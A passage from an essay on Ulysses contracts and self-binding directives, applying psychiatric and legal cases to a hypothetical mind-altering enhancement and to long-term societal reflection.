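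In psychiatry's version, the self-binding directive, a patient agrees while well to compulsory treatment during a later crisis, and she can't revoke the agreement during that crisis. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., who had agreed in advance to take part in research on an experimental drug and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override his refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

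In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons that 565 people with bipolar disorder on a British charity's mailing list gave for their views. Of these, 463 supported such directives, and 411 of the supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Another 65 people rejected them, including 26 who thought that their judgement when unwell was still valid. One respondent described being happy and productive while manic, and feared that no psychiatrist would believe it. Only about 6 per cent of those invited completed this survey or a parallel one for carers, so the proportions may not hold for patients in general.

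Dutch law has regulated these directives since 2008. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that the patient must be at least 16 and that an independent doctor must confirm that she can make the decision. The directive has to state when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of and how long it may last. Authorising treatment can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic patient may have spent her savings. Directives can also go out of date or be unavailable in a crisis. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few patients complete one.

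Even a quick and well-drafted directive would not work for Ruth as it does for a patient with bipolar disorder. The patient usually recovers, and can then say whether she is glad that her doctors overruled her. Enhanced Ruth won't recover her earlier standards unless someone uses the switch. Doctors also overrule the patient because illness has impaired her ability to decide, which Scholten and colleagues describe as making treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. Enhanced Ruth can still do this, using her new values.

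### Giving someone else the switch

Ruth could leave the switch with her husband and ask him to use it if the operation makes her life worse by her present standards. He would be a custodian, someone who can reverse the change but does not undergo it. Dutch and other self-binding directives similarly involve a partner, relative or friend who watches for early warning signs and gets treatment started. Engineers who want AI systems to be corrigible also rely on people outside the system to judge when it needs correcting.

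The arrangement helps only if he can tell a good change from a bad one. If he would use the switch after 50 per cent of bad changes and 10 per cent of good ones, the operation has an expected value of 6 points for Ruth. But if he mostly misses the woman he married, he might use it after 80 per cent of bad changes and 70 per cent of good ones. The expected value would then be −2.25, even though he is much more likely to reverse a bad change than in the first case.

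Relatives can also have interests that conflict with the patient's. Scholten and colleagues found that people who work with or use self-binding directives worried about relatives and doctors influencing what a patient writes. The researchers suggest involving a neutral party, such as a peer support worker. A stranger would have less to gain from Ruth's return but would know less about what she used to care about. Any custodian's standards may also change after she chooses him. Her husband, for example, might come to prefer her enhanced after living with her that way for ten years.

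### A trial that ends by itself

Instead of relying on another person, Ruth could have an implant that switches itself off after a month and stays off unless she renews it, much as some laws expire unless legislatures renew them. The advantage is that doing nothing restores the old state, which favours the earlier standards.

Much depends on when she decides whether to renew. If she decides on the last day of the month, she will still be enhanced and will judge by her later standards. She will renew, and the trial will have made no difference. If the implant has to switch off first, her old standards return with her old mind, and she can decide by those. Switching off loses her 5, but suppose that restarting loses her nothing. A good result is then worth 45 to her and a bad result −5. The expected value is 20, close to the 22.5 she would get if she could trust herself to undo every bad result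 and no good one.

This is the most promising safeguard for a change like Ruth's, but it has two weaknesses. Enhanced Ruth will know that unenhanced Ruth may refuse to switch the enhancement back on, so she has a strong reason to disable the timer, and someone else would have to guard it. Unenhanced Ruth also may not learn much from the month. If her old mind can't follow what she was thinking, she may remember little except that she was happy, which she had expected anyway. Many other changes, such as becoming a parent, don't allow a trial at all.

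### People who stay as they were

The families who stayed at 0 on Leah's scale and the islanders who kept their ferry preserve the earlier standards without any contract. A society that planned for this could make sure that some people always remained unchanged and compare everyone else with them, much as medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones to find out what a drug has done.

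To track a change in what people value, and not just in something like asthma, a society would have to write down its measures before the change, as the Parkinson's patients in Cleveland did. Otherwise the people who have changed will tend to choose measures on which they do well. Even if the measures were chosen in advance, they may read the results and not care.

An unchanged group could do more if it had some power, such as a veto over the next step. It would then be a custodian with many members, so one person's loneliness or greed would be less likely to decide the matter. But its members would also drift over the years, and their children might want to join those who have changed. To keep the comparison going, the society would have to discourage them, and it is hard to see what right it would have to do so. People who decline a change for their own sake are a useful reminder of the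 earlier standards, but they have no duty to their neighbours to remain unchanged.

### A long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have recommended a long reflection before decisions that would bind everyone forever. During this period, humanity would be safe from destruction, avoid doing anything permanent and work out what is worth doing. This applies Fisher's advice about the forest to the whole future, because people put off the choice until they know more instead of trying to undo a bad one.

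*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, decisions that are hard to reverse will come in quick succession, by default without time for extended deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century at ten times its actual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, however, points out that delaying an action often reduces its total benefit and sometimes means missing the chance to take it.

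A deeper problem is who will do the reflecting. Some people argue that humanity should make sure it survives even if its future might be bad, because our descendants could always choose extinction later. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a terrible future would probably be terrible because the people or machines in charge were cruel, indifferent or unable to cooperate. They would be the least likely to choose extinction for moral reasons. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who conclude that only the relatively good futures contain much option value. The case of the headaches and the lost love raises the same problem on a much smaller scale.

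The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, who is sympathetic to this criticism but thinks option value still counts for something. Descendants who reflect carefully will know more than we do, and may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. That is a good reason to want them to exist, but it doesn't make such descendants likely. One reader of the post imagined machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips and first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

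Reflection could also change the people who do it. Even if they start with good intentions, they might end up endorsing something that would once have horrified them. Someone who thinks that careful argument improves moral views will accept this, much as Giang accepts becoming less serious. Someone who wants to protect particular present values will want to know in advance which conclusions are possible, but ruling out some conclusions from the start would make the process less reflective.

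### Overruling the later person

If Ruth's husband uses the switch while she is begging him not to, he overrules a competent adult about her own mind. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, discuss patients who ask in advance for compulsory care because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. They accept that doctors may overrule a patient who can't make the decision, if treatment would help her. But they think these patients usually can decide, and that overruling them is strong paternalism even though they asked for it before changing their minds.

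The simplest reply is that contracts would be pointless if people could leave them whenever they changed their minds. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that contract law gives little weight to regret, and argues against favouring the later self. Yet it also describes courts that make exceptions for matters of great personal significance. A contract that holds Ruth to a former way of thinking surely concerns such a matter, unlike one for the sale of a car.

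*Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) offers a better reply, that respecting people includes respecting their plans for the future. If nobody may enforce J.S.'s plan, he can't make one that covers the periods when he most needs it. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* adds that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who is competent enough to refuse treatment may still have been more competent when she signed. This may well be true of someone sliding into mania. In Ruth's case, the same argument would favor her later judgment over her earlier one, since the enhanced woman would be the better reasoner.

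*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a condition that explains why the cases differ. A person has authority to bind herself only if, of her earlier and later decisions, the earlier one better expresses the values she still holds at the later time. Ulysses still wants to get home while he strains at the ropes, and his orders to the crew express that desire. The same is plausibly true of many patients in a crisis. But if enhancement replaces Ruth's standards, her earlier instructions express values she no longer holds, and by this condition her husband may not enforce them.

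If the condition is correct, Ulysses contracts lose their authority in exactly the cases that worry Agar most. They remain legitimate when something has led a person away from values she still holds, and she then has some reason of her own to go back.

Ruth could object that enhanced Ruth has no complaint about the arrangement, because she would not exist without it. Ruth would have refused the operation if her husband had not agreed to hold the switch. But a couple might have a daughter only because they expect her to run the family farm, and they would still have no right to make her farm. Similarly, if enhanced Ruth is entitled to decide about her own mind, it is hard to see how the condition on which Ruth agreed to the operation could take that right away.

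A time limit weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Dutch directives must set a maximum length for compulsory treatment, and Ruth might likewise give her husband the switch for only three months. Her new standards would have had little time to settle, and she would have built less of her life around them. But he would still be overruling her, and some losses might take longer than three months to appear.

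### Stopping moral progress

When he was young, the man who lost his prejudice against people of another faith could have signed a Ulysses contract, giving his friends the pill that restores the prejudice and telling them to slip it to him if they ever saw him eating with those people. By his earlier standards, they would be saving him from corruption. A high *q* would make the safeguard very effective, and the calculation would not show that it was doing harm.

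One reply is to let custodians consider only how a change came about, which is close to Ammann's test of legitimacy. They could undo changes that result from deception, isolation or drugs, but not those that result from argument or experience. The man would keep his new friends. Miriam's family would have grounds to act if her sect had lied to her and isolated her. It is unclear how the rule applies to Ruth, who freely chooses a device that will change her without persuading her of anything.

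Another reply is that nobody should enforce a contract to restore an attitude that leads someone to wrong others. This answers the cases of the prejudiced man and the segregationist, who might otherwise have used a constitution to bind his grandchildren. But custodians would use the standards of their own time to decide which attitudes wrong others, and in a segregated town most of them would have decided wrongly.

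Safeguards that only delay a change are easier to defend, because they eventually allow moral progress. But the people a delay harms are often not the ones who wanted it. If a town had required a ten-year wait before integrating its schools, black children would have spent those ten years in segregated ones. A wait is easiest to justify before a decision that nobody could later correct, such as giving an AGI the power to enforce one constitution for ever. It is harder to justify for school integration, which the town could have carried out at once and still debated afterwards.
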